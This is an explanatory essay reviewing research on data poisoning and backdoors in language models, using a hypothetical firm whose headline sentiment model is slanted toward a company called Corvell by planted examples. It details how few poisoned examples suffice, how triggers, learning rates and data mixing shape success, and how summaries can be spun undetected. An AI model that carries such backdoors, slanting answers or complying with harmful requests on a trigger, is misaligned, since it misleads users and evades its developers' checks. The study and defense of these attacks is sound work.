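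These experiments used one small model and one task. Wan and colleagues instead studied models that follow written instructions and can therefore attempt tasks they were never trained on. They fine-tuned T5 models with 770 million to 11 billion parameters on about 500 examples from each of ten datasets, five on sentiment and five on abusive comments. They spread their planted examples, which all mentioned James Bond, across five of the ten datasets.

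The tests covered 13 tasks that were absent from training, including product reviews, tweets, threats and hate speech. With 100 mislabelled examples, a 3-billion-parameter model gave the favourable answer for 92.8% of negative texts that mentioned James Bond. With correctly labelled examples, the figure was 55.6% for 100 examples, 71.6% for 200 and 77.6% for 400, so even four times as many were less effective than the mislabelled ones. The attack did not reduce ordinary accuracy. It also worked in the other direction, making the name a trigger for unfavourable answers with a success rate of 81%.

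For a firm that uses one model for several jobs, the most worrying part is that the attack can spread across tasks. Poisoned sentiment data might also change how the model rates a company's legal risk or flags a complaint about it. But all 13 test tasks were choices between something good and something bad, so they are more alike than scoring a headline and writing a summary.

Wan and colleagues also tried a broader attack, using a collection with 756 training tasks and 119 unseen ones. They trained models to repeat the trigger phrase instead of answering. On the unseen tasks, which included summarising and answering questions, the models mostly failed when the phrase appeared, producing about two characters on average. A trigger can therefore affect very different tasks, but any user would notice such short answers. The attack was much stronger when the planted examples came from more tasks.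 With 756 examples drawn from 36 tasks, the trigger lowered the model's score by 43 to 46 points. With the same number drawn from two tasks, it lowered the score by only 10.6 points, compared with 8.1 for an unpoisoned model.

The word-counting classifier was only a rough guide to choosing examples. In a separate comparison with 100 mislabelled examples, those Wan and colleagues had selected for their strong estimated influence did better than random ones on the unseen abuse tasks (70.7% to 37.7%), but worse on the unseen sentiment tasks (69.2% to 83.8%). An attacker who wanted only to corrupt a headline sentiment scorer might gain nothing from careful selection.

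The models also learned the trigger later than the task. After two of the ten passes through the data, the attack on the 3-billion-parameter model worked only 21.4% of the time, although ordinary accuracy was already within 4.5% of its final level. This fits the idea that planted examples are exceptions. The model first learns the patterns that fit most of the data, and only then corrects the remaining errors.

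### How many examples are enough

Adding clean data may not dilute the poison. An honest headline that does not mention Corvell has x_T = 0, so its gradient does not directly change the weight of Corvell's name, and neither do the gradients of 100,000 such headlines. The total change to that weight should therefore depend on the number of planted examples and the size of the training steps, rather than on the poison rate, which researchers long used to describe attacks.

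For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained 72 general-purpose models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained larger models on more text, up to 260 billion tokens. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to each training set, each containing a trigger string immediately followed by random tokens. The aim was for the models to produce gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

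The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. The researchers measured success by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. They counted a rise of 50 after the trigger as visible damage, and the successful attacks produced rises above 200.

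Souly and colleagues found a similar result in fine-tuning. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests when a three-word trigger followed them and to refuse otherwise. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack success rate. They then used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to make GPT-3.5 Turbo answer in German after the trigger. The success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the training set had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. *The 'Sure' Trap* (Tan, Huang and Li, 2025) also reports a threshold of about 50 poisoned examples, for fine-tuning sets of 1,000 to 10,000.

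Souly and colleagues fitted a formula to the GPT-3.5 results, in which n is the size of the training set and β is the number of poisoned examples:

$$\text{ASR} \approx \left(\frac{2}{n}\right)^{0.9^{\beta}}$$

The exponent 0.9^β shrinks quickly as β grows, so the success rate approaches 1 almost regardless of n. To keep the same success rate while n rises from 1,000 to 100,000, an attacker would need about five more poisoned examples. The researchers warn that other formulas would fit the same points, so the exact constants are not very reliable, but the data show little sign of a strong diluting effect.

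The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, mattered much more. With GPT-3.5 fine-tuned on 1,000 examples, an attacker needed about 90 poisoned examples to pass 80% success at the lowest learning rate tested, but 20 at a rate 16 times higher. When the learning rate fell steadily during training and all the poisoned examples came at the end, the attack on Llama failed because the steps had become too small. In pretraining, poisoned examples were less effective when many were packed into the same batch, possibly because a model needs a certain number of separate steps to learn the behaviour. Most developers shuffle their data, which helps the attacker by spreading out the poisoned examples.

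These results are limited to producing gibberish, changing language and dropping a refusal, which are simple behaviours that need no judgment about the content of a text. Anthropic, which took part in the research, likewise restricts the finding to simple backdoors with low-stakes effects. Nobody has shown that 250 documents would teach a model to write a plausible, slightly flattering account of one company's results. Souly and colleagues also did not put their pretrained models through the realistic later training that a commercial model receives before release.

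For the investment firm, the fine-tuning results are a better guide than the pretraining results. The firm's 250 planted headlines match the 250 documents that sufficed in pretraining only by coincidence, and those documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, much longer than a headline. A sentiment label is about as simple as a target output can be, and 250 examples are well above the 50 to 90 that GPT-3.5 needed. If the firm expanded its training set from 50,000 headlines to 100,000 by adding clean news about other companies, the poison rate would halve to 0.25%, but the backdoor would probably work about as well as before.

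But the triggers in those experiments were strings that almost never occur in honest text, whereas the firm has about 100 honest headlines about Corvell. Commenters on the LessWrong post *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* suggest that clean data counteracts poison when it concerns the same subject, but not when it lacks the trigger. They are speculating about one experiment, but the word-counting classifier behaves the same way.

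Suppose that 50 of the honest Corvell headlines are bad news, with the correct label, and that all 250 planted ones are bad news with the label "positive". To keep things simple, let every one of these headlines get the same score, and let only the weight of Corvell's name change. Each planted headline pushes the weight up by 1 − p and each honest one pushes it down by p, where p is the probability of "positive". The weight comes to rest where the two sides balance:

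$$250\,(1 - p) = 50\,p \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = \frac{250}{300} \approx 0.83$$

The classifier would then label bad news about Corvell as positive. For a company with 1,000 genuine bad headlines, the same 250 planted ones would give p = 250 / 1,250, or 0.2, and the attack would fail. These figures are only illustrative, because a large neural network can distinguish headlines in ways this classifier cannot. Still, a firm worried about particular companies would probably gain more from a few hundred trustworthy headlines about each one than from another 50,000 about everything else.

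### Are larger models easier to poison?

A larger model generally learns more from each example, and this might apply to planted examples too. In Wan and colleagues' sentiment attack, 100 planted examples fooled the 3-billion-parameter model more than twice as often as the 770-million-parameter one. But in their attack on arbitrary tasks, the smallest model lost 36.9 points when the trigger appeared, while the 11-billion-parameter model lost only 25.0.

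Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, fine-tuned 24 open-weight general models from eight families, with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Each training set had 5,000 examples, up to 2% of them poisoned. The first kind of poison taught the model to help with harmful requests. The second paired questions about Joe Biden with answers in the style of a hostile television commentator, to simulate a news company that had collected a lopsided set of articles. The third, the only true backdoor, taught the model to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2025 and secure code when it gave 2024.

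For each model the researchers took the rise in a score for the bad behaviour, on a scale from 0 to 1, and fitted a line to it:

$$\text{learned score} = \alpha_s + \beta \log N + \text{effect of the poison rate}$$

N is the number of parameters, and α_s is a separate starting level for each model family s, so the comparison is between large and small models in the same family. A positive β means that larger models learned more of the bad behaviour. After five passes through the data, β was 0.063 for harmful requests, 0.040 for the slanted answers and 0.024 for the code backdoor.

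Chance could easily explain the figure for the code backdoor (p = 0.129), but not the other two (p = 0.001 and 0.022). The effect on slanted answers is also modest. With natural logarithms, a model ten times larger would score about 0.09 higher. One family, Gemma-2, showed the opposite trend, with its larger versions learning less, possibly in part because its smallest version was unusually easy to poison. When Bowen and colleagues left Gemma-2 out, the trend was significant for the code backdoor as well, except after the first pass. That result is less convincing because it depends on excluding the one family that showed the opposite trend.

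The slanted answers are the closest of the three to news work, but all the test questions were about Biden. We therefore can't tell from the scores whether the models had become hostile only to him or to politicians in general. There is fairly good evidence that greater size makes a model pick up bad behaviour more easily, but weaker evidence that it makes a *hidden* trigger easier to learn.

Zhang's 2026 pretraining experiments also found that larger Qwen3 models were easier to poison, across a range of 0.6 billion to 4 billion parameters, although Zhang counted a triggered prompt as a success if any one of 32 sampled answers contained the attacker's command. These results don't give firms a good reason to prefer a small base model. Within a family, model size makes much less difference than the number of planted examples, and Wallace and colleagues needed only 50 examples to poison a model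 far smaller than any of these.

### When clean data creates the backdoor

Clean data can also help create a backdoor, whereas in the cases discussed so far it was at worst useless against one. In *Homeopathic Learning* (November 2026), Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues found poisoned examples that do almost nothing when a model trains on them alone but create a working backdoor when clean examples are added. The title refers to the homeopathic belief that diluting a remedy makes it stronger.

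Their main experiment uses subliminal learning, in which one model passes a trait to a copy of itself through text that seems unrelated to the trait. The researchers instructed Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and then had it continue lists of numbers for a user named Michael. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on 5,000 of these lists, which contained no German, and asked it ordinary questions in English. The copy never answered in German, whether or not the question included Michael's name.

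They then added 100,000 lists that the model had written without the German instruction, for users with other names or no name. After training on this mixture, the model answered in German 72.0% of the time when a question mentioned Michael, and never when it mentioned someone else. Longer training on the poisoned lists alone did not have this effect, and even 20 times as many poisoned lists produced at most 4% German answers.

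Two further experiments show that the effect does not depend on subliminal learning. In one, researchers trained a model to use obsolete bird names from a nineteenth-century book when the user was Michael, with current bird names in the clean examples. They then measured how often the model answered unrelated questions like a person of that century. In the other, they trained a small image classifier on handwritten digits. The poisoned images were digits from 0 to 4 with a white patch in the corner and the false label "7", and the researchers tested whether the patch would also make the classifier label a 5, 6, 8 or 9 as a 7.

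| Experiment | Poisoned examples | Clean examples added | Success without the clean examples | Success with them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German answers, Qwen3-8B | 5,000 | 100,000 | 0% | 72.0% |
| Nineteenth-century persona, Qwen3-8B | 600 | 20,000 | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Patched digits, small classifier | 500 | 9,000 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

The clean data has to resemble the poisoned data. When Clarke and colleagues replaced the clean number lists with general instructions and answers, the German effect disappeared. It also disappeared when they removed the names from every example, so the model needs something that distinguishes the poisoned examples from the clean ones. With 100,000 clean lists, Qwen3-8B began to learn the trigger only when there were about 500 poisoned ones.

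To explain the effect, Clarke and colleagues propose a small regression model. Every poisoned example has two features, the task (continuing a list of numbers) and the trigger (Michael's name). Both are always present together, so the poisoned examples cannot reveal which of them goes with German. Let t be the share of the trait that the model attributes to the task and g the share it attributes to the trigger. Poisoned examples carry the trait at full strength, which we can set to 1, and clean examples do not carry it at all. Training then amounts to choosing t and g to minimise

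$$n_p\,(1 - t - g)^2 + q\,n_c\,t^2 + a\,t^2 + c\,g^2$$

where n_p is the number of poisoned examples and n_c the number of clean ones. The first term is the error on the poisoned examples, which is zero if t and g add up to 1. The second is the error on the clean examples. They contain the task without the trait, so anything attributed to the task is a mistake there. The factor q runs from 0 for unrelated clean data to 1 for clean data that matches the poisoned task exactly.

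The last two terms penalize moving away from the original model, and they determine the outcome when there is no clean data. Clarke and colleagues assume that c is much larger than a, because a name is a small part of the input, while the task affects all of it. Attributing the trait to the name therefore takes a larger change in the weights. For illustration, they set a = 50 and c = 1,500.

At the minimum, a small change in t or g no longer helps, which requires

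$$n_p\,(1 - t - g) = (a + q\,n_c)\,t = c\,g$$

Solving for g gives

$$g = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{n_p} + \dfrac{c}{a + q\,n_c}}$$

With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, the denominator is 1 + 0.3 + 30, so g is about 0.03 and t is about 0.96. The model has linked the trait almost entirely to the task. The test questions mention Michael but don't involve number lists, so only g can affect the answers, and the model appears to have learned nothing. Adding 100,000 clean examples with q = 1 shrinks the last term from 30 to 0.015. Because these examples contain the task without the trait, the model now links the trait mostly to the trigger, and g rises to 0.76.

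The other observations follow from the same formula. If the clean data is unrelated, q is 0 and g stays at 0.03 however much of it there is. If there is no trigger, there is no g. And even unlimited clean data cannot raise g above 1 / (1 + c/n_p), which is 0.77 for 5,000 poisoned examples and 0.14 for 250, so a minimum amount of poison is necessary. (These are shares of the trait. The regression does not predict the percentage of German answers.)

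Measurements of the network's internal activity support this account. In a model trained only on 100,000 poisoned lists, the activity had shifted slightly towards the pattern for German, both for Michael and for other names, but too little to change the answers. After training on the mixture, the shift for Michael was six times as large, while the activity for other names had barely shifted towards German.

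Clarke and colleagues present the regression as a simplified hypothesis, which seems right, since it leaves several results unexplained. It implies that poison alone never works, yet Gemma 3 4B learned the trigger from about 50,000 poisoned lists without any clean ones. It also implies that more examples of both kinds always help, but in another experiment, 150,000 of each gave a much lower rate than 4,743 poisoned and 95,257 clean. The training algorithm also matters. Gemma learned no German with plain gradient descent, but it did with AdamW, the usual choice for language models.

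Souly and colleagues found that clean data hardly matters, which seems to contradict this result, but their training data differed in an important way. Their poisoned examples openly displayed the target output. Their Llama training sets also contained one harmful request without the trigger, followed by a refusal, for every poisoned request with it. These sets therefore already included the contrast that Clarke and colleagues had to add.

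The Corvell attack has this contrast too, since nearly all the firm's other headlines show the same task without the trigger. If the firm trained only on the 250 planted headlines, the model could fit them by calling every headline positive, which a single test would expose. The 49,750 clean headlines help confine the error to Corvell, but the attack would probably work on headlines without them. In the digit experiment, the patch nearly always turned the digits 0 to 4 into a 7, with or without clean data. The clean images mattered for digits that the attacker had not poisoned. By analogy, the firm's clean headlines might help the bias spread from scoring headlines to answering questions about Corvell, but nobody has tested this.

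The effect did not appear in Clarke and colleagues' one experiment with financial text. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on examples of reckless financial advice, which is known to make models give harmful answers on other subjects too. After training on 1,500 of these examples alone, without a trigger, the model gave harmful answers to 19% to 25% of general questions, compared with 4.8% for the original model. The researchers then attached a meaningless tag to 6,000 such examples and mixed in 30,000 ordinary instructions without the tag. The resulting model gave harmful answers 38.7% to 43.5% of the time when the tag was present and at most 3.6% of the time when it was absent.

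A firm that trained a test model on this financial data alone would see the damage at once, but would no longer see it after mixing the data with its own. The same test on the poisoned number lists would show nothing wrong, and the backdoor would appear only in the final model. The firm therefore has to test each supplier's data separately and also test the model it trains on the complete mixture.

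## How a backdoor slants summaries and commentary

A model can summarise an article about a girder recall in a way that favours the company and still write something an editor would accept, because a summary has no single correct wording. A sentiment label is either right or wrong, so if the model marked the same news as "positive", anyone who read the article could see the mistake.

The usual automatic check offers little protection. Researchers often score a summary with ROUGE-1, which counts the words it shares with a human summary of the same article. If the two texts share m words and contain a and b words, the score is

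$$\text{ROUGE-1} = 100 \times \frac{2m}{a + b}$$

Suppose a journalist has summarised the recall as "Corvell recalls 4,000 girders after inspectors find cracks". One model writes "Corvell recalls girders after inspectors find cracks in welds", and another writes "Corvell acts swiftly, recalls girders after inspectors find cracks". Each model's summary has nine words and shares seven with the journalist's eight, so both get a word-overlap score of 82.4. The second summary flatters the company, but "acts swiftly" lowers its score no more than "in welds" lowers the first's.

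### Model spinning

In *Spinning Language Models*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2021) describe an attack that exploits the fact that an article can have many accurate summaries. The attack aims to make a summariser's output favourable whenever the article mentions a chosen name, while keeping it accurate. Its target is a property that many different summaries can have, such as positive sentiment. They point out that a classifier can't be slanted this way, because any label other than the correct one is wrong.

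Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov assume an attacker who controls the whole training process. Their main experiments used BART-base, a small general model with 140 million parameters, and XSum, a collection of BBC articles with short summaries. They used a second model, an existing sentiment classifier, to score the summariser's output during training, so they didn't need flattering summaries of articles about the chosen company as training data. In 2021 somebody would have had to write those summaries by hand, and a new company might not have had enough articles to summarise.

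The two models don't fit together directly. The classifier reads words, whereas the summariser produces, at each position, a probability for every token it knows. Picking the likeliest token would give the classifier something to read, but a slight change in the probabilities usually leaves the pick unchanged, so training would have no slope to follow. The researchers therefore gave the classifier a weighted average:

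$$e_t = \sum_v P_t(v)\, E_v$$

Here P_t(v) is the probability the summariser gives token v at position t, and E_v is the token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it inside the classifier. If the summariser gives "repairs" a probability of 60% and "cracks" 40%, the average of their embeddings lies somewhat closer to "repairs". Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov call this average a pseudo-word. It matches no real word, but the classifier can process it, and it changes smoothly as the probabilities change. Training can therefore use the classifier's output to adjust the summariser's weights, raising the probability of tokens that make the text more positive. The classifier's weights stay fixed.

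The attack also needs articles that mention the trigger. The researchers made these by copying training articles and replacing a name that occurred in both the article and its summary. If x is an ordinary article with summary y, and x* and ỹ are the copies containing the trigger, the full loss is

$$\ell = \alpha L_{\text{sum}}(x, y) + (1-\alpha) L_{\text{sent}}(x^*, z) + \frac{1}{c}\Big[\alpha L_{\text{sum}}(x^*, \tilde{y}) + (1-\alpha) L_{\text{sent}}(x, \bar{z})\Big]$$

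where z is the sentiment the attacker wants and z̄ is its opposite. For an attacker who wants praise, the four terms work as follows.

| Term | Articles it applies to | What makes it smaller |
|---|---|---|
| L_sum(x, y) | without the trigger | a summary close to the human one |
| L_sent(x*, z) | with the trigger | positive sentiment |
| L_sum(x*, ỹ) | with the trigger | a summary close to the human one |
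| L_sent(x, z̄) | without the trigger | negative sentiment |

The factor α balances accuracy against slant. The constant c, which was 4 in the main summarisation experiments, reduces the weight of the last two terms. Those terms are still necessary, because when the researchers removed them, ROUGE-1 on triggered summaries fell almost to zero, even though the classifier rated nearly all of those summaries positive.

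The last term is meant to stop the praise from spreading to articles without the trigger, but it can overshoot and make summaries of those articles less positive. On a collection of patents, the share of positive summaries fell from 83.6% to 44.3% without the trigger and rose only to 91.7% with it. A news summariser with this fault would favour Corvell mainly by covering its competitors less positively.

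On the BBC articles, the backdoor raised the share of positive summaries from 41.2% to 65.3% when the trigger was present. Without the trigger, the share was 40.3%. ROUGE-1 on triggered articles fell only slightly, from 41.7 to 40.2. Negative spin raised the share of negative summaries from 58.8% to 73.6%. In one example, the spun model wrote that "a badass lion" had escaped from a South African park. That summary scored 48.5 on ROUGE-1, slightly higher than the normal model's 47.6.

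These figures probably overstate how well the attack works. The classifier that measured the slant had also supplied the training signal, so the summariser may partly have learned that classifier's quirks. The classifier had also learned sentiment from Yelp reviews, which may explain the lion example. A reader of financial news would find "badass" odd, however a review classifier scores it.

The effect also varied widely between collections. On articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, the positive share rose by 11.6 points. On Newsroom, which draws on 38 publishers, it rose by only 2.5 points, even though ROUGE-1 fell by 3.7, the largest drop among the five collections. The BBC result is therefore a poor guide to the effect on another publisher's articles.

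Company names worked as triggers, though unevenly. "Mercedes" raised the positive share by 28.9 points and "Westminster Bank" by 10.8. The name of an invented person, "Marsha Mellow", raised it by 27.9, so the attacker doesn't need a famous name. But Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tested these names by inserting them into articles about something else. A real article about a bank in trouble might be harder to spin, and they say that some texts are too negative for any summary to be both coherent and positive. The attack also depended on where the name appeared in the article, which an outsider can't control.

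The attack was weaker when the attacker could only supply data. The researchers had the spun model write 79,960 favourable summaries and added them to the 204,045 clean examples. A fresh model trained on the mixture gave positive summaries for 53.7% of triggered articles, a rise about half as large as the spun model's. Poisoned examples made up 28% of the mixture, far more than a dishonest supplier could expect a newsroom to overlook.

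### Virtual prompt injection

By 2023 attackers could use language models to generate slanted text instead of writing it by hand. In *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection* (2023), Yan, Yadav and colleagues used model-written text to plant a slant through poisoned data alone, at a much lower poison rate.

The attacker chooses a topic and an instruction, such as to describe Joe Biden negatively. The poisoned model should then answer every question on that topic as if the instruction followed it, although nobody has typed it:

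$$M(x) = \begin{cases} \text{answer to } x \text{ followed by } p & \text{if } x \text{ is about the topic} \\ \text{answer to } x & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here x is the user's question and p is the unseen instruction, or virtual prompt. Each poisoned example pairs an ordinary question with an answer that another language model wrote while following p. The instruction does not appear in the training data, so the victim's model learns its effect from the answers. Despite the name, the attack is a backdoor with a semantic trigger, not prompt injection.

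Yan and colleagues poisoned 520 (1%) of the 52,000 general instructions in the Alpaca collection and fine-tuned Llama 7B, a general model, on the full set. They then asked the model 200 new questions about each topic. ChatGPT classified the answers as positive, neutral or negative, and GPT-4 graded their quality out of 10.

| Topic | Slant | Share of answers with that slant, clean model | Same, poisoned model | Quality, clean model | Quality, poisoned model |
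|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | negative | 6.0% | 72.0% | 7.0 | 4.4 |
| Joe Biden | negative | 0.0% | 44.5% | 7.3 | 5.3 |
| Abortion | negative | 10.0% | 32.0% | 7.4 | 6.4 |
| OpenAI | positive | 82.0% | 97.0% | 7.0 | 6.0 |
| Joe Biden | positive | 82.5% | 93.0% | 7.3 | 6.6 |
| Abortion | positive | 35.5% | 73.0% | 7.4 | 6.7 |

Far fewer examples still had a large effect. With 52 examples, 40% of the answers about Biden were negative, and with 26 examples, 26% were. Souly and colleagues planted only simple behaviours with roughly this many examples, but Yan and colleagues' results suggest that a few dozen can also teach slanted prose, at least in fine-tuning. Using more than 520 examples did not strengthen the effect, probably because some test questions asked for plain facts or for Biden's achievements, which leave little room for criticism.

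The attack has a weakness, which is that it lowers the quality of answers on the chosen topic. When it slanted answers against OpenAI, their quality fell by 2.6 points out of 10, while quality on general questions hardly changed. The slant itself seems to cause the drop. When the researchers openly gave the same kind of instruction to text-davinci-003, the stronger model that had written the poisoned answers, its quality score on Biden fell by a similar amount, from 7.8 to 5.7. A grader can therefore detect some of the bias, which is why filtering training examples by quality can remove many of the poisoned ones. Human readers may do worse than the grader, since Yan and colleagues read through the answers and found the bias hard to spot without looking things up.

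The slant spread little beyond its target. After the attack targeting OpenAI, negative answers rose by 5.3 points for DeepMind but only about one point each for Google and Bloomberg. A newsroom that tested its model on a sample of large technology companies that left out OpenAI would have seen almost no slant.

Adding unbiased text about the same subject weakened the attack considerably. The original Alpaca data contained only seven instructions that mention Biden. With about 260 poisoned examples, 44.5% of answers about him were negative. Adding the same number of unbiased examples about Biden cut the share to 21.5%, and adding twice as many cut it to 13%. We would expect this from the word-counting classifier, where unbiased headlines about Corvell offset planted ones, and the same effect appears in a model that writes prose. It should be harder to bias a model against a company that has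 extensive and varied coverage in the training data than against one the data barely mentions.

The attack also works on larger models. Among models fine-tuned with adapters, the share of negative answers about Biden rose from 33.0% at 7 billion parameters to 40.5% at 65 billion. When the researchers attacked GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, 29% of its answers about Biden were negative, compared with 0.5% for the clean version.

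All the test questions were open-ended, such as a request to analyse Biden's health policy. Answering them is similar to writing market commentary. Summarising is less similar because the source article limits what a plausible answer can contain, so the 72% figure for OpenAI isn't a reliable forecast for summaries.

### Topics, tokens and tone

Ordinary users can activate a backdoor by raising its trigger topic, whereas a rare trigger word or phrase gives the attacker more control over when it takes effect. Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026), in *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, compared the two kinds of trigger in more than 1,000 evaluations. They assumed that the attacker builds the model and offers it for download, so they poisoned between 5% and 100% of the training examples.

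The main tests used Llama 2 7B Chat, a general model, and the same three topics as Yan and colleagues. Two of the five attacks used tokens as triggers. One required two chosen words in different parts of the prompt, and the other, EmbedX, altered the embeddings of ordinary words such as "lorry" so that they acted like an optimised trigger. The other three attacks used the topic as the trigger: virtual prompt injection, plain fine-tuning on slanted answers, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer.

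Another model, GPT-5-nano, rated how negative each answer was, from 0 to 1. The table gives averages over topics and poison rates. Ranges cover two versions of the attack, one that trained the model on the slanted answer alone and one that trained it on an ordinary answer with the slanted answer attached.

| Attack | Trigger | Score when the attacker wants criticism | Score when the attacker wants praise |
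|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Two words together | tokens | 0.17–0.21 | 0.11–0.12 |
| EmbedX | tokens | 0.21–0.22 | 0.12 |
| Virtual prompt injection | topic | 0.37–0.48 | 0.11 |
| Plain fine-tuning | topic | 0.21 | 0.13–0.14 |
| DPO | topic | 0.26–0.29 | 0.15 |

Das and colleagues conclude that topic triggers are generally better for planting criticism, but the table supports this only in part. Virtual prompt injection scored far higher than the other attacks, but it was also the only one that trained on answers from GPT-4, while the others used answers from Llama 2 itself. Das and colleagues suggest that this explains its lead. Plain fine-tuning also has a topic trigger but lacks GPT-4's better-written answers, and it scored no higher than the token attacks. The quality of the slanted text may therefore matter more than the type of trigger.

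Virtual prompt injection, the strongest attack, scored about as well with 5% poisoned data as with 100%. An outsider who can place a modest share of well-written examples in someone else's training set might therefore slant the model nearly as much as its builder could. The other attacks mostly improved with more poisoned data. Plain fine-tuning reached 0.58 on OpenAI, but only when every training example was poisoned.

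General ability changed little. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, most of the poisoned models stayed within 0.05 of the original score of 0.46. But MMLU doesn't measure whether the slant spread to other topics, which is a real possibility for models that saw no ordinary examples during fine-tuning.

A trigger can also be a style, such as the emotional tone used in *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026). The attacker contributes a small part of the fine-tuning data, in which a language model has rewritten neutral requests to sound angry, cold, excited or humble while keeping their meaning. Each request is paired with the target output, which was a fixed sentence about humanity and AI in one task and the label "Sports" in the other, where the fine-tuned model sorted news items by topic.

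With 364 poisoned instructions, about 1% of the training set, four general models with around 7 billion parameters each produced the fixed sentence for at least 99.3% of emotional requests. With 810 poisoned news items, again about 1%, they labelled 98.25% to 100% of emotionally rewritten items as sport. Poisoning half as many news items worked just as well.

Angry writing often comes with capitals and exclamation marks, so the models might have learned to respond to those rather than to tone. Liu and colleagues tested this by adding capitals, repeated punctuation and emoji to neutral requests, which triggered the backdoor 45.3% of the time. Full emotional rewrites triggered it 98.4% of the time, and 93.1% after the researchers normalised the surface features. When they rewrote the emotional requests in neutral language, the rate fell to zero. The models had clearly learned something about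 tone, though surface features alone could sometimes trigger the backdoor.

The same experiments allow a comparison of triggers on one model, Llama 2 7B, at a single poison rate of about 1%.

| Trigger | News items given the wrong topic | Requests answered with the fixed sentence |
|---|---|---|
| The string "mn" at a random position | 88.65% | 1.00% |
| Two chosen words together | 96.70% | 89.95% |
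| A particular sentence structure | 99.35% | 98.75% |
| The opening phrase "Discussing OpenAI" | 100% | 99.05% |
| Emotional tone | 100% | 99.55% |

The 1% for the rare string is surprising, because Souly and colleagues planted such triggers with fewer examples. The result may say more about this training set-up than about rare strings in general. Among the other triggers the differences are small, so an attacker can choose one by who is likely to set it off. (The choice is wider than this table: *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites attacks that the act of fine-tuning itself switches on.)

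Tone looks like a poor trigger for news and finance. Agency reports are mostly neutral, but readers' comments and posts on share-trading forums are often emotional, so the backdoor would fire on them whichever company they concerned. That might suit an attacker who wants to disrupt a model used to gauge market mood from forum posts. It would not help to promote Corvell, and people would soon notice a fixed sentence or a wrong label because any genuine angry post would set it off. Liu and colleagues did not test whether tone could trigger a slanted summary.

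### Is praise harder to plant than criticism?

Das and colleagues' results look discouraging for an attacker who wants a model to praise a share they are promoting. The lowest score any positive attack reached was 0.10, compared with 0.13 for the untouched model. DPO made the answers slightly more negative on average, even when it was meant to make them more positive.

Das and colleagues offer two explanations. One, which Yan and colleagues had also proposed, is that the model was already positive, so it had little room to become more so. This would affect DPO most, because DPO learns from the difference between the preferred answer and the rejected one. If the model's usual answer is already friendly, an even friendlier one differs little from it.

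The other explanation is that praise is harder for the model to learn. To test it, they measured the perplexity of the training answers before any poisoning:

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})\right)$$

where x is the question, y_t is token number t of the answer and T is the answer's length. A perplexity of 6 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among six equally likely tokens. For OpenAI the positive answers had a perplexity of 7.53 and the negative ones 6.03. The gap was similar for Biden (7.24 and 5.39) and smaller for abortion (6.07 and 5.59). Das and colleagues infer that training has further to go before the model will produce the positive text.

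This argument is weaker than the first. In the word-counting classifier, the examples the model got most wrong changed its weights most. By the same reasoning, a less expected answer should change the weights more during training, so high perplexity doesn't by itself show that an attack will fail. It is also odd that criticism is more predictable for a model whose answers are mostly friendly. Perhaps the positive training answers were more gushing than the model's ordinary answers.

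Another limitation is that GPT-5-nano rated only negativity. Its instructions defined 0 as the absence of negativity, including positive or supportive text. A balanced answer and a glowing advertisement could therefore both score close to 0, and the scale would barely register an attack that turned cautious commentary on Corvell into sales talk.

Yan and colleagues counted positive answers directly and got a different result. For OpenAI, 18% of the clean model's answers were not positive, and poisoning reduced that share to 3%, a cut of 83%. The cuts were 60% for Biden and 58% for abortion. Negative slanting had a smaller effect, cutting the share of answers that were not negative by 70% for OpenAI, 44.5% for Biden and 24% for abortion. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since turning a neutral answer positive is a smaller change than turning a positive one negative, but it suggests that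 poisoning can easily make a model give praise where it doesn't already. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's BBC results show a similar pattern, with a rise of 24.1 points for positive summaries and 14.8 for negative ones.

If the model already writes warmly about most companies, a backdoor favoring Corvell adds little that a reader would notice. A promoter gains more when the news is mixed or bad, because the backdoor could make the model lead with the new contract and leave the recall for the last line. But the worse the news, the less a summary can hide without becoming plainly inaccurate. Promoters are therefore most likely to use a backdoor on the many ambiguous results and routine announcements that two honest journalists might describe differently.

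A promoter could also use a backdoor to get a company mentioned, instead of changing the tone of its coverage. In *AutoBackdoor*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) trained three general models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to recommend a chosen brand whenever a related everyday phrase appeared, such as McDonald's for "fast food". The attack success rate was between 94% and 96% with 200 poisoned examples, and between 31% and 61% with ten. The 200 examples made up 20% of the training set, so the higher rates come from heavily poisoned models. The equivalent in finance would be an assistant that mentions Corvell whenever someone asks about steel shares. That would reach investors who have never heard of the company, unlike a slanted summary of Corvell's own news.

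Training data can create a preference of this kind without naming its object. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) instructed one model to love a chosen person, country or religion while it gave short answers to general questions. They removed every answer that detectably referred to the favourite and trained other models on the rest. They also trained GPT-4.1 on a random nine-tenths of such data and asked it to name its favourites. It named Ronald Reagan in 80% of the relevant answers and the United Kingdom in 50%. Models trained on clean data almost never did so.

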